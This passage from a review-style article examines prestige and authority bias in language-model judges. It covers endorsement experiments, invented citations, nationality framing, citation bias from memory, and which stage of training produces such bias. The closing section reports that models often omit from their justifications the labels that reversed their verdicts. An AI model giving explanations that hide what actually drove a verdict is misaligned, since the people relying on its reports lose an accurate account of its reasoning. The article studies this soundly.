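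The strong instruction also helped the commercial models much less than the average suggests. Calculated from the published rates, the average flip rate fell from about 56% to 38% for the five small models, but only from about 25% to 20% for the three commercial models.

### Endorsements by students and experts

Exam questions have correct answers, unlike the recommendation task, so they can show whether a cue leads a model to a wrong answer. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, they added a line saying that someone thought the answer was, for example, B. They varied that person's expertise across four levels and made the endorsed answer either right or wrong.

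The researchers took the answer letter to which each model gave the highest probability, without having the model write anything. This removes random variation between runs. The table shows how the endorsements changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, it answered 54.3% correctly.

| Endorser | Change when the endorsed answer was right | Change when it was wrong |
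|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

A physician's wrong answer therefore lowered the model's accuracy far more than a student's did. It also concentrated the model's probability on fewer answers, so the model became more confident but less accurate.

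Oddly, in the first row, a first-year student's right answer lowered accuracy more than a wrong one did. This would happen if the model tended to avoid whatever the beginner chose. Similarly, on the same questions, a first-year student's right answer lowered Gemma 2's accuracy by 8.3 points, and a wrong one raised it by 2.4. Low standing may therefore count against an answer, not just fail to support it.

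Comparing accuracy with and without an endorsement can mislead, because the added line may affect accuracy whoever the endorser is. Qwen 2.5 14B became 18.1 points *more* accurate on these questions when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. Avoiding that answer could explain part of the gain. But accuracy also rose by 6.2 points when the student endorsed the right answer, so the extra line probably had some effect of its own, perhaps by making the model more likely to reply with a single letter. Comparing two endorsers avoids this problem because both versions include the line. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model was 6.3 points less accurate than with no endorsement, and 24.4 points less accurate than when the student did so.

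Mammen and colleagues also report that reasoning models were about as easy to mislead as the others. But they recorded each answer before the model could reason, so their results can't support a general claim about reasoning. A model that reasoned first might better resist a wrong endorsement, or it might write an argument for the physician's answer.

The researchers then looked for the effect inside the models. They took questions with correct answers, wrote each answer once in an expert's style and once in a beginner's, and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. No prompt named the writer's profession. They averaged the difference in activations between the two styles to get a steering vector, a direction in activation space that roughly separates expert from beginner prose.

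When a physician endorsed a wrong answer to a medical question, subtracting this vector moved the model's accuracy back towards its level without an endorsement. Adding the vector made endorsements from people of low standing more persuasive. The vector was derived from writing style but changed the effect of a job title, which suggests that the model represents the two in related ways.

But this is early evidence. Mammen and colleagues don't report a comparison with a random vector of the same size, which would show whether any change that large weakens the endorsement. They also don't report whether subtracting their vector made the models ignore physicians who were right.

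### Invented citations, majority opinion and model names

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested LLM judges with a framework called CALM, which alters one feature of a comparison between two answers and checks whether the judge still prefers the same one. They also ran the unaltered comparison twice to measure how often the judge's preference changes without any alteration, a control that the recommendation study lacks.

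"Authority" in CALM means an invented citation attached to an answer. In one example, the researchers added a made-up arithmetic textbook, with an author and page number, to a short calculation. In separate tests, they told the judge that 90% of people preferred one answer, and revealed which language models had written the answers. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed, calculated from the published rates.

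| Judge | Identical rerun | Invented citation | Majority opinion | Model names shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.4% | 33.8% | 31.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.4% | 15.4% | 36.2% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 21.3% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| GLM-4 | 11.6% | 20.4% | 31.0% | 16.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.5% | 13.5% | 39.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 9.6% | 22.1% | 29.0% | 12.3% |

An invented citation changed about 15% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, but simply asking again changed about as many. For ChatGPT, the citation changed 24 percentage points more verdicts than asking again did. The citation and majority tests used only 150 comparisons each, so differences of a few points could be chance.

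Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest flip rate of the six models for invented citations and the highest for majority opinion. Testing a model on one social cue therefore doesn't show whether it resists others. Showing the names of the models that wrote the answers had little effect, at most about 6 points above the baseline.

Citing invented books or quotations interfered with verdicts more than citing invented web links did. The size of the claimed majority made little difference.

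### When a label changes the question

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested nationality, a cue with no fixed prestige ranking. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten descriptions of the source, including no source, "a person", "a person from China" and the name of a language model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

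When no source was given, the models' average agreement levels with the statements were above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. The largest overall drop was 6.2 points, for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On international politics, its agreement fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6.

Germani and Spitale found that the effect of attributing a statement to a Chinese person depended heavily on what the statement claimed. There was no visible penalty on environmental topics, and DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese person. On healthcare, statements attributed to Americans got lower ratings, especially from Grok 2. A general disdain for Chinese authors would have lowered their ratings on most topics.

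Individual cases suggest that agreement fell because the statement didn't fit what the model associated with the author's country. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwanese independence 85% agreement when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". In its reasoning, it wrote that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the supposed author was American. Its stated objection was that the proposal didn't match the American healthcare system.

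Germani and Spitale conclude that the models judge a statement partly by whether it fits the position they expect from the source's country. If so, the models fail a user who wanted the statement assessed on its merits. But this failure differs from prestige bias, and lowering the weight a model gives to high status wouldn't correct it.

### Stories by people and stories by machines

The same study compared "a person" with "an LLM" as the source and found very small effects. Compared with no label, "an LLM" lowered agreement by 0.3 to 0.9 points in three models and raised it by 0.6 points in o3-mini. The label "a person" also lowered agreement slightly in those three models, so part of the drop came from naming any source at all.

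Models seem to show a clearer preference when judging fiction. Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, had ChatGPT 4 write three short stories in Italian in the manner of Roald Dahl. Four models then filled in a questionnaire about each story 100 times under each of three labels: human, AI, or human and AI together. Across the 3,600 responses, the models consistently rated the same story lower when the label named only an AI, even though that was the true label. The joint label did not lower ratings.

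Some of the questions are about whether the story could win a literary prize and whether critics would consider it an important work of children's literature. Critics and prize juries may well hold AI authorship against a story, so a model could lower its answer because it correctly predicts their reaction. Questions about whether the story is beautiful or boring better test the model's own rating. There were also only three stories and, as with the ten papers in the peer-review audit, repeating the test many times reveals little about other fiction.

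### What makes a cue strong?

Ye and colleagues found that their judges changed more verdicts on answers drawn from human preference data than on factual questions. But they tested invented citations and majority opinion only on the preference data, and features such as length and emotional tone on the factual questions. The difference could therefore come from the kind of task or the kind of cue, so it doesn't establish the common suggestion that social cues matter most for subjective tasks.

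In the exam experiment, by contrast, Mammen and colleagues found that endorsements changed the models' answers most often in mathematics, which has the most objective answers of the three subjects. The mathematics questions were very hard for the models, which had to answer without writing out any working. They got between 18% and 36% right, and guessing among the five options would score about 20%.

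Uncertainty explains both observations better than subjectivity does. A cue that doubles the odds of an answer would raise the model's probability for that answer from 50% to 67%, but only from 95% to 97%. The same cue therefore has a large effect on a close decision and almost none on a clear one, whether the decision is close because it is a matter of taste or because the model can't solve the problem. This may also help explain why swapping paper labels changed 58% of recommendations on text summarization and only 16% on attention mechanisms, although Jinadu and colleagues didn't measure how evenly matched the candidates were.

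A model with high average accuracy can still be swayed by a strong enough cue. Phi-4-Reasoning was the most accurate model on one of the two sets of medical questions, answering 69.5% correctly when no endorsement was given. Its accuracy fell by 37.9 points when a physician endorsed a wrong answer.

The evidence on model size is only suggestive. In the recommendation task, the three commercial models changed fewer answers than the five small ones. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model that Jinadu and colleagues tested separately, changed 37.6% of its recommendations after the swap, compared with 22.4% for GPT-5.4. This suggests that being commercial doesn't make a model more resistant to the swap. But GPT-5.4 is also much newer than GPT-4o mini and had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. There are also no repeat-run baselines, so some of the difference may come from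 larger models giving more consistent answers from run to run.

All these explanations assume that cues have weights that add up. Lee (2026), in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, tested that assumption on six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one scenario, the model had to give a single sleeping bag to one of two people injured in a disaster. Lee varied whether the prompt gave their occupations (surgeon and nurse) and whether it included a medical report of the surgeon's injury. If the cues added up, the report would have the same effect with or without the occupations. In two of the five models where this could be tested, the occupations changed the report's effect, but in opposite directions.

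In a second scenario, a student and a professor each claimed that the other had struck first. The models' advice tended to protect the student when the student had the medical report, but that protection disappeared or reversed when the professor had it. In both versions, the person with the report also had a visible facial injury, which may have contributed, and a handful of scenarios can't establish a general rule. But if cues do interact like this, the weights from the paper-recommendation pilot may not hold for new combinations of labels, such as an unknown author at a famous venue.

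## When is it a mistake to count reputation?

Counting an author's reputation can make a verdict more accurate when the judge can't assess the text reliably. It is a mistake if the user wanted a judgement of the text alone, or if the judge is wrong about how much sources differ.

### Reputation as evidence

Suppose a judge reads a paper and forms an imperfect impression of its quality, *x*. The judge also knows *m*, the average quality of papers from that author or university. If quality and reading errors both follow bell curves, the most accurate estimate is a weighted average:

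estimate = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *x*, where *w* = *t*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

Here *s* is the spread of quality among papers from one source, and *t* is the typical size of the reading error (both are standard deviations). The less accurate the reader, the larger *w* is, and the more the reader should rely on the source's average rather than the text. *What do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna, 2017) uses the same kind of weighting to model how journal editors combine their own impression of a paper with what they already know about it.

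Papers from two hypothetical universities average 6 and 5 points, with *s* = 1 at both. A judge reads the same paper under each university's name and forms an impression of 6 both times.

| Reader | *t* | *w* | Estimate under stronger name | Estimate under weaker name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Poor | 2 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

Both readers make the best use of what they know, but a swap test would detect a shift in both, and the poor reader's shift would be four times as large. The size of a shift therefore can't distinguish a prejudiced judge from a poor reader who uses names sensibly.

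The gain in accuracy from seeing the university's name can be small, especially for a judge who reads accurately. If half of all papers come from each university, a judge who can't see the name has to pull every estimate towards the overall average of 5.5. Seeing the name reduces the typical error by about 8% for the poor reader and 2% for the accurate one.

### Can a label be informative when the texts are identical?

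In ordinary submissions, an affiliation may be a clue to things a reader can't check in the manuscript, such as how carefully the authors collected their data. Howell and colleagues argue that any effect of the university's name in their audit was bias, because the manuscripts were identical and the name therefore carried no information about the work. That is true for the experimenters, who assigned the names, but GPT-4o-mini had no way to tell that the names were arbitrary. Similarly, a doctor who sees the same X-ray with two invented patient ages may reasonably reach two diagnoses, because the fault is in the false ages rather than in the decision to consider age.

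Howell and colleagues also consider the objection that favouring prestigious laboratories is rational selection: an editor who expects stronger submissions from them could reasonably decline a weaker-seeming paper. Howell and colleagues reply that the model judged each manuscript without competing submissions or a limit on how many it could accept. Competition for space also wouldn't explain the model's lowered quality scores, which were the audit's most reliable result.

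This reply refutes an argument based on scarce space, but the weighted average doesn't depend on scarcity. A judge with an uncertain impression of a single paper would still score its quality lower under the weaker university's name.

A stronger objection is that the model's assumptions about universities may be false. Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the names, fields and universities in the audit. The odds that a CV described a tenured academic were about 26 times higher for Harvard and Stanford than for the low-prestige universities. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions, so a model's associations with prestige can be badly wrong. But the CVs don't show whether the penalty in the review scores was too large, because tenure doesn't measure paper quality and a different model reviewed the papers.

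### When the judge is wrong about the source

Economists study a similar problem in hiring and pay. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) defines statistical discrimination as a gap in average pay between groups with the same distribution of skill. It distinguishes how favourably employers perceive a group from how much they can learn about each member's skill.

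A false belief does more harm when the judge reads badly, because the judge gives it more weight in the weighted average. Suppose papers from both universities average 6 points, but the judge believes that the second university's average is 5. The accurate reader then underrates the second university's papers by 0.2 points on average, and the poor reader by 0.8. If a judge finds some authors' work harder to assess, perhaps because the topic or style is unfamiliar, any false belief about those authors will harm them more.

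### Judging the text alone

Even an accurate belief about an author may not help to answer the question the judge was asked. In *No Peeking*, a philosophical defence of blind review, Ballantyne and Celniker (2024) call information "task-relevant" if it is good evidence for answering that question. An author's fame may help to predict how much attention a paper will get, but it is poor evidence about whether the paper's statistical method suits its data.

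Ballantyne and Celniker consider a hard case for their view. A reviewer knows that 95% of an author's past papers are good, and the reviewer's own judgement is less reliable than that. It seems the reviewer should then trust the record.

As an invented example of how much the record could matter, suppose the reviewer judges 80% of good papers and 80% of bad papers correctly, and 95 of this author's 100 papers are good. The reviewer would wrongly fault 19 of the good papers and rightly fault 4 of the 5 bad ones, so 19 of the 23 faulted papers, or 83%, would be good. A reviewer who trusted the record would recommend every paper by this author, regardless of what they found when reading it.

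Ballantyne and Celniker reply that reviewers don't have such a record, because they see an author's published papers but not the manuscripts that failed. Suppose this author also wrote 50 bad manuscripts that were never published. Then only 95 of the author's 150 papers are good, and a paper that the reviewer faults has a 30% chance of being good, so the reviewer's own reading matters again.

Records also go out of date when authors change topics, methods or collaborators, or work less hard. Ballantyne and Celniker conclude that reviewers will never be able to tell when a record is a proper basis for judging a new paper. They therefore recommend hiding authors' identities unless doing so has a significant downside.

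Their claim seems too strong for an automated judge. An organization that scores thousands of papers could compare those scores with later outcomes and estimate how much the names help. But until it does, it has little basis for deciding how much weight to give the names, so hiding them is safer.

Jinadu and colleagues give another reason to object to the influence of prestige in their recommendation task. The user asked for the paper that best addressed a research question, but prestige changed the model's choice, which the model didn't disclose. The researchers wouldn't call this influence bias if the user had asked for highly cited work.

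Disclosure also matters because whoever reads a score may count the author's reputation a second time. Suppose an editor receives the accurate reader's scores from the earlier example, mistakes them for judgements of the text alone, and gives reputation the same 20% weight again. The gap between the two universities grows from 0.2 to 0.36 points, although the editor has learned nothing new about either.

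### One judge for many decisions

A human editor who relies too heavily on reputation affects one journal, but a widely used model could repeat the same error at many. Suppose each judge has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer's paper because the name is unfamiliar. If the newcomer tries three journals with independent judges, the chance that all three make this mistake is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If all three journals use the same model with the same prompt, and its verdict doesn't vary between runs, the chance stays at 30%.

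Using models from different developers would help only if their errors differed. In the recommendation task, pairs of models chose the same paper 43.9% of the time on average, compared with about 10% if they chose at random. Pairs among the three commercial models agreed more than 60% of the time. However, much of this agreement may be about which paper best answers the question.

Jinadu and colleagues also measured whether different models changed their recommendations on the same questions after the label swap. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the average agreement was 0.14. This suggests that the models' errors overlap only partly, though random variation between runs would also lower the figure.

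Other biases appear to be more widely shared among models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models, from nine organizations, rated texts as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated when the texts were in African American Vernacular English rather than Standard American English. This bias concerns dialect rather than reputation, but it shows that switching to another developer's model may not remove a bias.

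Howell and colleagues warn that small biases in peer review can compound into large disparities. Jinadu and colleagues expect models to amplify the Matthew effect at the expense of emerging researchers and smaller institutions. Neither experiment followed authors over time, so both claims are predictions.

The weighted average suggests that a false belief about a source need not grow by itself. Suppose two universities produce equally good papers, but a judge starts out believing that one university's papers are a point worse. Each year, the judge updates this supposed gap to match the difference between the average scores it has just given the two universities. The accurate reader's gap shrinks to 0.2 points after one year and 0.04 after two. The poor reader's gap is still 0.33 points after five years. If an editor counts reputation again each year, as in the earlier example, and the poor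 reader learns from the editor's scores, its gap is still 0.82 points after five years.

In this example, the false gap persists but doesn't widen. The disadvantage would grow only if something else happened, such as rejected authors losing the grants and jobs that would have helped them write better papers.

### Do names make judgements more accurate?

The most direct test is to have judges score the same papers with and without names, then see which scores better predict later quality. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* did this with human reviewers. The two sets of ratings predicted about equally well which conference submissions were eventually published. They were also similar at predicting poster quality, which judges rated for a subset of the submissions. Neither set predicted talk quality among the submissions accepted as talks.

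Ratings made with names visible should predict publication better than ratings made without them, since journals may prefer the same prominent authors. They had no clear advantage, which is evidence against showing names, although ratings this noisy could hide a small gain. The same test would be easy to run on a language model, which can score every paper with and without names.

Another test is whether papers with the same score turn out equally good on average, whoever wrote them, as they should if reputation gets the right weight. Card and DellaVigna's data on about 30,000 submissions to four economics journals allow a version of this test, with later citations as the measure of quality. Among papers with similar referee ratings, those by authors with eight recent publications received two to three times as many citations as those by authors with none. By this measure, the referees gave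 reputation too little weight, and the editors corrected only a small part of the error.

Famous authors might attract citations that their papers don't deserve. To check, Card and DellaVigna showed economists pairs of papers, one by prolific authors and one by authors with few recent publications, and asked how many citations each should have relative to the other. The economists put the prolific authors' relative citations only 2% below the actual figure, with a standard error of 5%, which gives no sign that prolific authors are over-cited. But the economists saw the actual citation counts, which may have anchored their answers, and the authors' reputations may have influenced them too.

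These findings differ from the finance and computer science experiments, where reviewers favoured prominent authors. Even within economics, researchers disagree about what Rebecca Blank's 1991 randomized trial at the *American Economic Review* showed. Howell and colleagues cite it as evidence that hiding names reduced acceptance rates for authors from top institutions, while Card and DellaVigna cite it as evidence that hiding names raised those authors' relative acceptance rates, though they note that one of the estimates behind this reading is imprecise. The right weight for reputation may therefore differ between fields and journals, and a model that learned one field's habits could be wrong in another.

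Reputation also shouldn't replace reading the work where expert judgement adds information. Matt Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes Li and Agha's study of funded research grants. Better review scores predicted more publications and citations, even among applicants with similar publication histories and institutions.

Finally, a judge who uses reputation to make up for uncertainty should rely on it less when the text is easy to assess. The exam experiment partly fits this pattern, because endorsements had the most effect on the very hard mathematics questions. Jinadu and colleagues suggest that giving models full papers instead of abstracts might reduce the influence of prestige, though they didn't test this. A swap test could give a model the abstract alone and then the whole paper. If the whole paper made the model's scores more accurate but changing the name still shifted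 them just as much, the model wouldn't be using reputation to make up for missing information.

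## Where in training does the bias come from?

Pretraining is the most likely source, but the evidence is indirect. No published study appears to have traced prestige bias to particular training documents or one stage of training. Researchers have instead looked at what models associate with universities, which papers they cite from memory, and where in training other biases arise.

### Associations from pretraining text

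In pretraining text, praise often appears near famous names. Suppose that sentences introducing a study call it "influential" 30% of the time if it comes from a famous university and 10% of the time if it comes from an obscure one. A model in training predicts this text best by giving the word those same probabilities. It can do this without distinguishing praise the study earned from praise the university's reputation attracted. If someone later asks the model to judge a paper from the famous university, the same association can make favourable words and high scores more likely.

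One way to look for such associations is to use a prompt that doesn't indicate how successful an academic is. A model's answer depends on the prompt and on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so any consistent difference in success between universities in the model's answers must come from the weights.

Howell and colleagues generated 8,000 synthetic CVs with prompts that left the model to fill in the career. CVs for the two low-prestige universities had about 63% fewer publications and 74% fewer citations than CVs for Harvard and Stanford, as calculated from the published regressions. The CVs also got the tenure gap backwards. Uneven coverage in the training data might explain this, since people write more about Harvard's eminent professors than about its postdocs and lecturers, but the CVs can't confirm it.

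The CVs also can't show which stage of training created the associations, because the model that wrote them, GPT-4.1-nano, had been through both pretraining and post-training.

### Which papers do models cite from memory?

Models also favour well-known work when they recall papers without searching. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) took 166 machine-learning papers published after GPT-4's training data ended. They hid which works the papers cited and asked GPT-4 to suggest references. About 64% of the suggestions were real works, and these had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the papers' original references. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for year, venue, title length and number of authors.

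GPT-4's tendency to cite famous papers may only reflect which papers it can recall, even though it looks like prestige bias. GPT-4 didn't favour the leading conferences more than human authors did, and it was more likely to invent a reference when the human author had cited a little-known paper. A model that mostly recalls famous papers will mostly cite them, even if it would rate an obscure paper just as highly.

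A follow-up, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), tested part of this explanation by asking GPT-4o for references for 10,000 papers from many fields. Over 60% of the real references it produced were among the most cited 1% for their field and year, more than twice the human rate. This result could have been inflated if the obscure references had failed to match real papers, so the researchers also compared the real references for each paper with an equal number of the human authors' most cited ones. The model's were still more highly cited. Failed matches therefore don't account for the whole gap, but the model may still find famous papers easier to recall.

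Newer models show a similar pattern. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, found that six models cited popular and older papers more than human authors did. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that 77% to 92% of the real references from ten models were open access, compared with 50% to 55% of the published literature. Open access makes a paper more likely to appear in training data but isn't a mark of prestige, so this result supports the explanation based on memory.

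Memory isn't the only cause either. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose up to 10 papers to cite from 30 candidates in the prompt, so they didn't have to recall any. The candidates had real titles and abstracts, but the experimenters invented the author names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. The models still concentrated their citations on a few papers far more than chance would predict, and different models tended to favour the same ones. Human experts showed no comparable effect.

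The experimenters believe these changes remove prestige, so they attribute the remaining concentration to something else. But a model might still recognize a famous paper from its title or abstract, as GPT-4o-mini did with some papers in the peer-review audit.

Citation experiments are good evidence that a paper's fame in the training data affects what a model writes, but weaker evidence that it affects how the model judges the paper's quality.

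### Does a bias follow the base model or the fine-tuning data?

Early evidence on other biases pointed to post-training. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with instruction-tuned versions, which had been further trained on example requests and answers. One test measured the certainty effect, a tendency to prefer a sure reward over a risky one that is worth more on average. For example, someone might take a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, which averages $3,200.

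The score for this bias was 0.00 for the original GPT-3, 0.24 for an instruction-tuned version and 0.67 for a version also trained on human feedback. The score also rose from 0.09 to 0.17 in Google's T5 and from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral 7B. Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, increased in all three families too. Results for a third bias were mixed.

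These comparisons show that biases can grow after pretraining, but not why. The instruction data might contain the bias, or instruction tuning might bring out a tendency that the pretrained model already had. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests these explanations by training two base models on each other's instruction data.

The base models were OLMo-7B, which normally uses an instruction dataset called Tulu-2, and T5-11B, which normally uses one called Flan. The researchers trained each model on each dataset three times, producing 12 models. Each of the three runs used a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples and some of the starting values.

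They then measured 32 biases in each model. Most tests compared answers to two versions of a question, one neutral and one containing something that might trigger the bias. Each model's results formed a list of 32 scores between −1 and 1. Models that share an instruction dataset should have similar lists if the biases come from that data, while models built on the same pretrained model should have similar lists if the biases come from pretraining.

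The researchers used a silhouette score to measure how well each grouping fitted. For each model, let *a* be its average distance from the other models in its group and *b* its average distance from the models in the other group. Its silhouette score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. An average score near 1 means the groups are clearly separate, and one near 0 means they overlap.

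| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The base model mattered more than the instruction data, but grouping models by base still produced loose clusters. Models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base. When the researchers compared the models on individual scenarios, the silhouette score was 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data. Both scores were statistically significant, so the instruction data had some effect too.

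OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the effect of the base model isn't purely due to pretraining text. To save computing power, the researchers trained only a limited set of added weights, which may have made it harder for the instruction data to change the models. This limitation is less of a concern because they found the same pattern in six fully fine-tuned models based on Llama 2 and Mistral.

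None of the 32 biases is prestige bias. The closest are probably the halo effect and the bandwagon effect, in which a model follows the majority. The scores for these two biases show how much can change from one training run to the next:

| Base model and instruction data | Halo effect, three runs | Bandwagon effect, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo with Tulu-2 | 0.35, 0.22, 0.35 | 0.02, 0.27, −0.02 |
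| OLMo with Flan | 0.12, 0.09, 0.14 | 0.12, −0.01, 0.23 |
| T5 with Tulu-2 | 0.07, −0.02, −0.03 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.31 |
| T5 with Flan | 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 | −0.05, 0.05, 0.03 |

The average halo score was 0.21 for OLMo and 0.06 for T5, which fits the paper's conclusion that pretraining matters most. But the Tulu-2 data produced a higher score than Flan in OLMo and a lower one in T5, so the effect of the data depended on the base model. The bandwagon scores vary so much between runs that the source of that bias is unclear.

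The two studies are compatible because post-training can make a bias stronger or weaker, while the pretrained model largely determines which biases are prominent. The later study also found that instruction tuning doesn't always strengthen biases. In OLMo, two of the three biases it examined before and after tuning fell below zero, to −0.13 and −0.32.

### Could human raters pass on the preference?

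The cross-training experiment didn't include learning from human feedback, another stage that could affect prestige bias. In this stage, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Training can turn a small preference among raters into a strong one in the model. Suppose raters see two equally accurate answers and choose the more authoritative-sounding one 60% of the time. A standard reward model represents this preference as a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Training that perfectly balances reward against this penalty multiplies the odds of the authoritative version by *e*^(0.41/β). With β = 0.2, a model would go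 from writing each version half the time to writing the authoritative one about 88% of the time.

However, this example concerns how a model writes rather than how it judges. The link to prestige bias would be more direct if developers trained an LLM judge to reproduce the preferences of human raters who favoured answers that cited famous people.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) states that learning from human feedback can worsen preferences already present in the training data. It cites earlier work for this but doesn't test it. The GPT-3 results are consistent with the claim, since the certainty effect was much stronger in the version trained with human feedback. But the certainty effect has nothing to do with authority, and any other differences in training between the two released models could also explain the result.

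Post-training could also increase deference because developers want models to trust certain sources, such as search results. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions saying that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note changed 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. In most models, the note had more effect than a self-described expert user endorsing the same answer. Training models to use retrieved information might contribute to this, but Kumar and Chopra didn't compare models before and after such training.

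Some apparent deference may be obedience to instructions. In a pilot for *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), describing a partner's credentials had little effect on how much a model deferred (a 6% asymmetry, *p* = 0.23). The asymmetry rose to 35% in the full experiment, where the prompt assigned senior and junior roles and stated whose judgement took precedence. The paper attributes the difference to training that teaches models to follow instructions. Such training may explain deference to an assigned superior, but it doesn't easily explain why a university's name changes a review score when the prompt doesn't mention rank.

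### Why might prestige bias outlast demographic bias?

Developers have tried to stop models from discriminating by race and gender, but they may not have made a similar effort with prestige. Howell and colleagues suggest that this explains why demographic effects are often small or even reversed, while prestige bias persists. They infer this from comparing studies of finished models, and didn't test it by measuring both biases before and after post-training. The soft ratings in *Justice in Judgment* fit the idea that post-training can hide a preference, but they don't establish it.

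In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) tested university and name cues in the same four models. The models scored otherwise identical applicants for scholarships, jobs, loans and grants from 0 to 10. Applicants from MIT scored 0.30 points higher on average than applicants from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42). The largest gap between applicants with English, Latin American and Arabic names was 0.09 points, which wasn't statistically significant (−0.02 to 0.20). The English name had the lowest average.

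Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that post-training has eliminated measurable discrimination by name but not prestige bias. Their experiment can't support that claim because it included only finished models. It also used just one name for each origin and an extreme contrast between universities, which were in different countries. When the researchers separated prestige from country in a second experiment, prestige had an effect of 0.19 points and country 0.13.

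Relevance could also explain the asymmetry. A degree from MIT may be evidence of an applicant's training, but an Arabic name isn't evidence of ability. A model that had learned to use only relevant information would respond more to the university even if nobody had trained it to ignore names.

Another possibility is that the association with prestige was stronger than the association with gender to begin with. In the synthetic CVs, the regression coefficients for a low-prestige university were five to six times as large as those for a woman's name, across publications, citations and tenure. In the audit's editor scores, the prestige penalty was also about five times the penalty for women (1.0% and 0.2%). If post-training had specifically reduced gender bias in judgements, this ratio should have been larger in the scores than in the CVs.

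The reviewer scores do fit that prediction, because they showed a prestige penalty but no significant overall effect of gender. So the evidence is mixed. The CVs and scores also came from different models, and post-training may have reduced gender differences in the CVs as well.

Language models still show demographic bias in some tests. Howell and colleagues cite a hiring audit in which models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, but also a mortgage study in which GPT models recommended more rejections and higher interest rates for Black applicants. The 19 models discussed earlier also rated African American Vernacular English as less professional. Post-training may have reduced models' response to obvious cues, such as names in job applications, but not to subtler ones.

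Kumar and Chopra's experiment shows how reducing one bias could leave a related one in place. They identified separate directions in the models' activations for endorsements by sources and by users. Removing the source direction from Qwen 3.5 reduced its agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points, but with wrong users by only 17. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with users by 42 points and with sources by only 11. If models also represent prestige and demographic cues separately, training against one might have little effect on the other.

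### How could researchers find the source?

Researchers could test the asymmetry hypothesis on an open model such as OLMo by running the same swap tests after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after learning from human feedback. Some versions would change the university and others the demographic cue. A pretrained model may not give a score when asked, but researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to different ratings. If the hypothesis is correct, both biases should be present after pretraining, and later training should reduce the demographic one much more.

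Cross-training could then show whether any change depends on the base model or the post-training data. Researchers would need several runs for each combination because the halo and bandwagon scores varied so much between seeds.

Finding which documents cause the bias would require changing the pretraining text. Researchers could invent two universities and mention them equally often, praising one and describing the other neutrally. If the trained model gave the same paper a higher score under the praised university's name, the praise would be the cause. A third university, described neutrally but mentioned much more often, would show whether familiarity alone also raises the score.

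## Do models mention these cues when they explain a verdict?

Models often don't mention these cues. In one experiment, a label reversed most of a model's verdicts, but it never mentioned the label in its justifications. How often models mention a cue varies widely with the cue, the task, and whether one reads the model's step-by-step reasoning or only its final answer.

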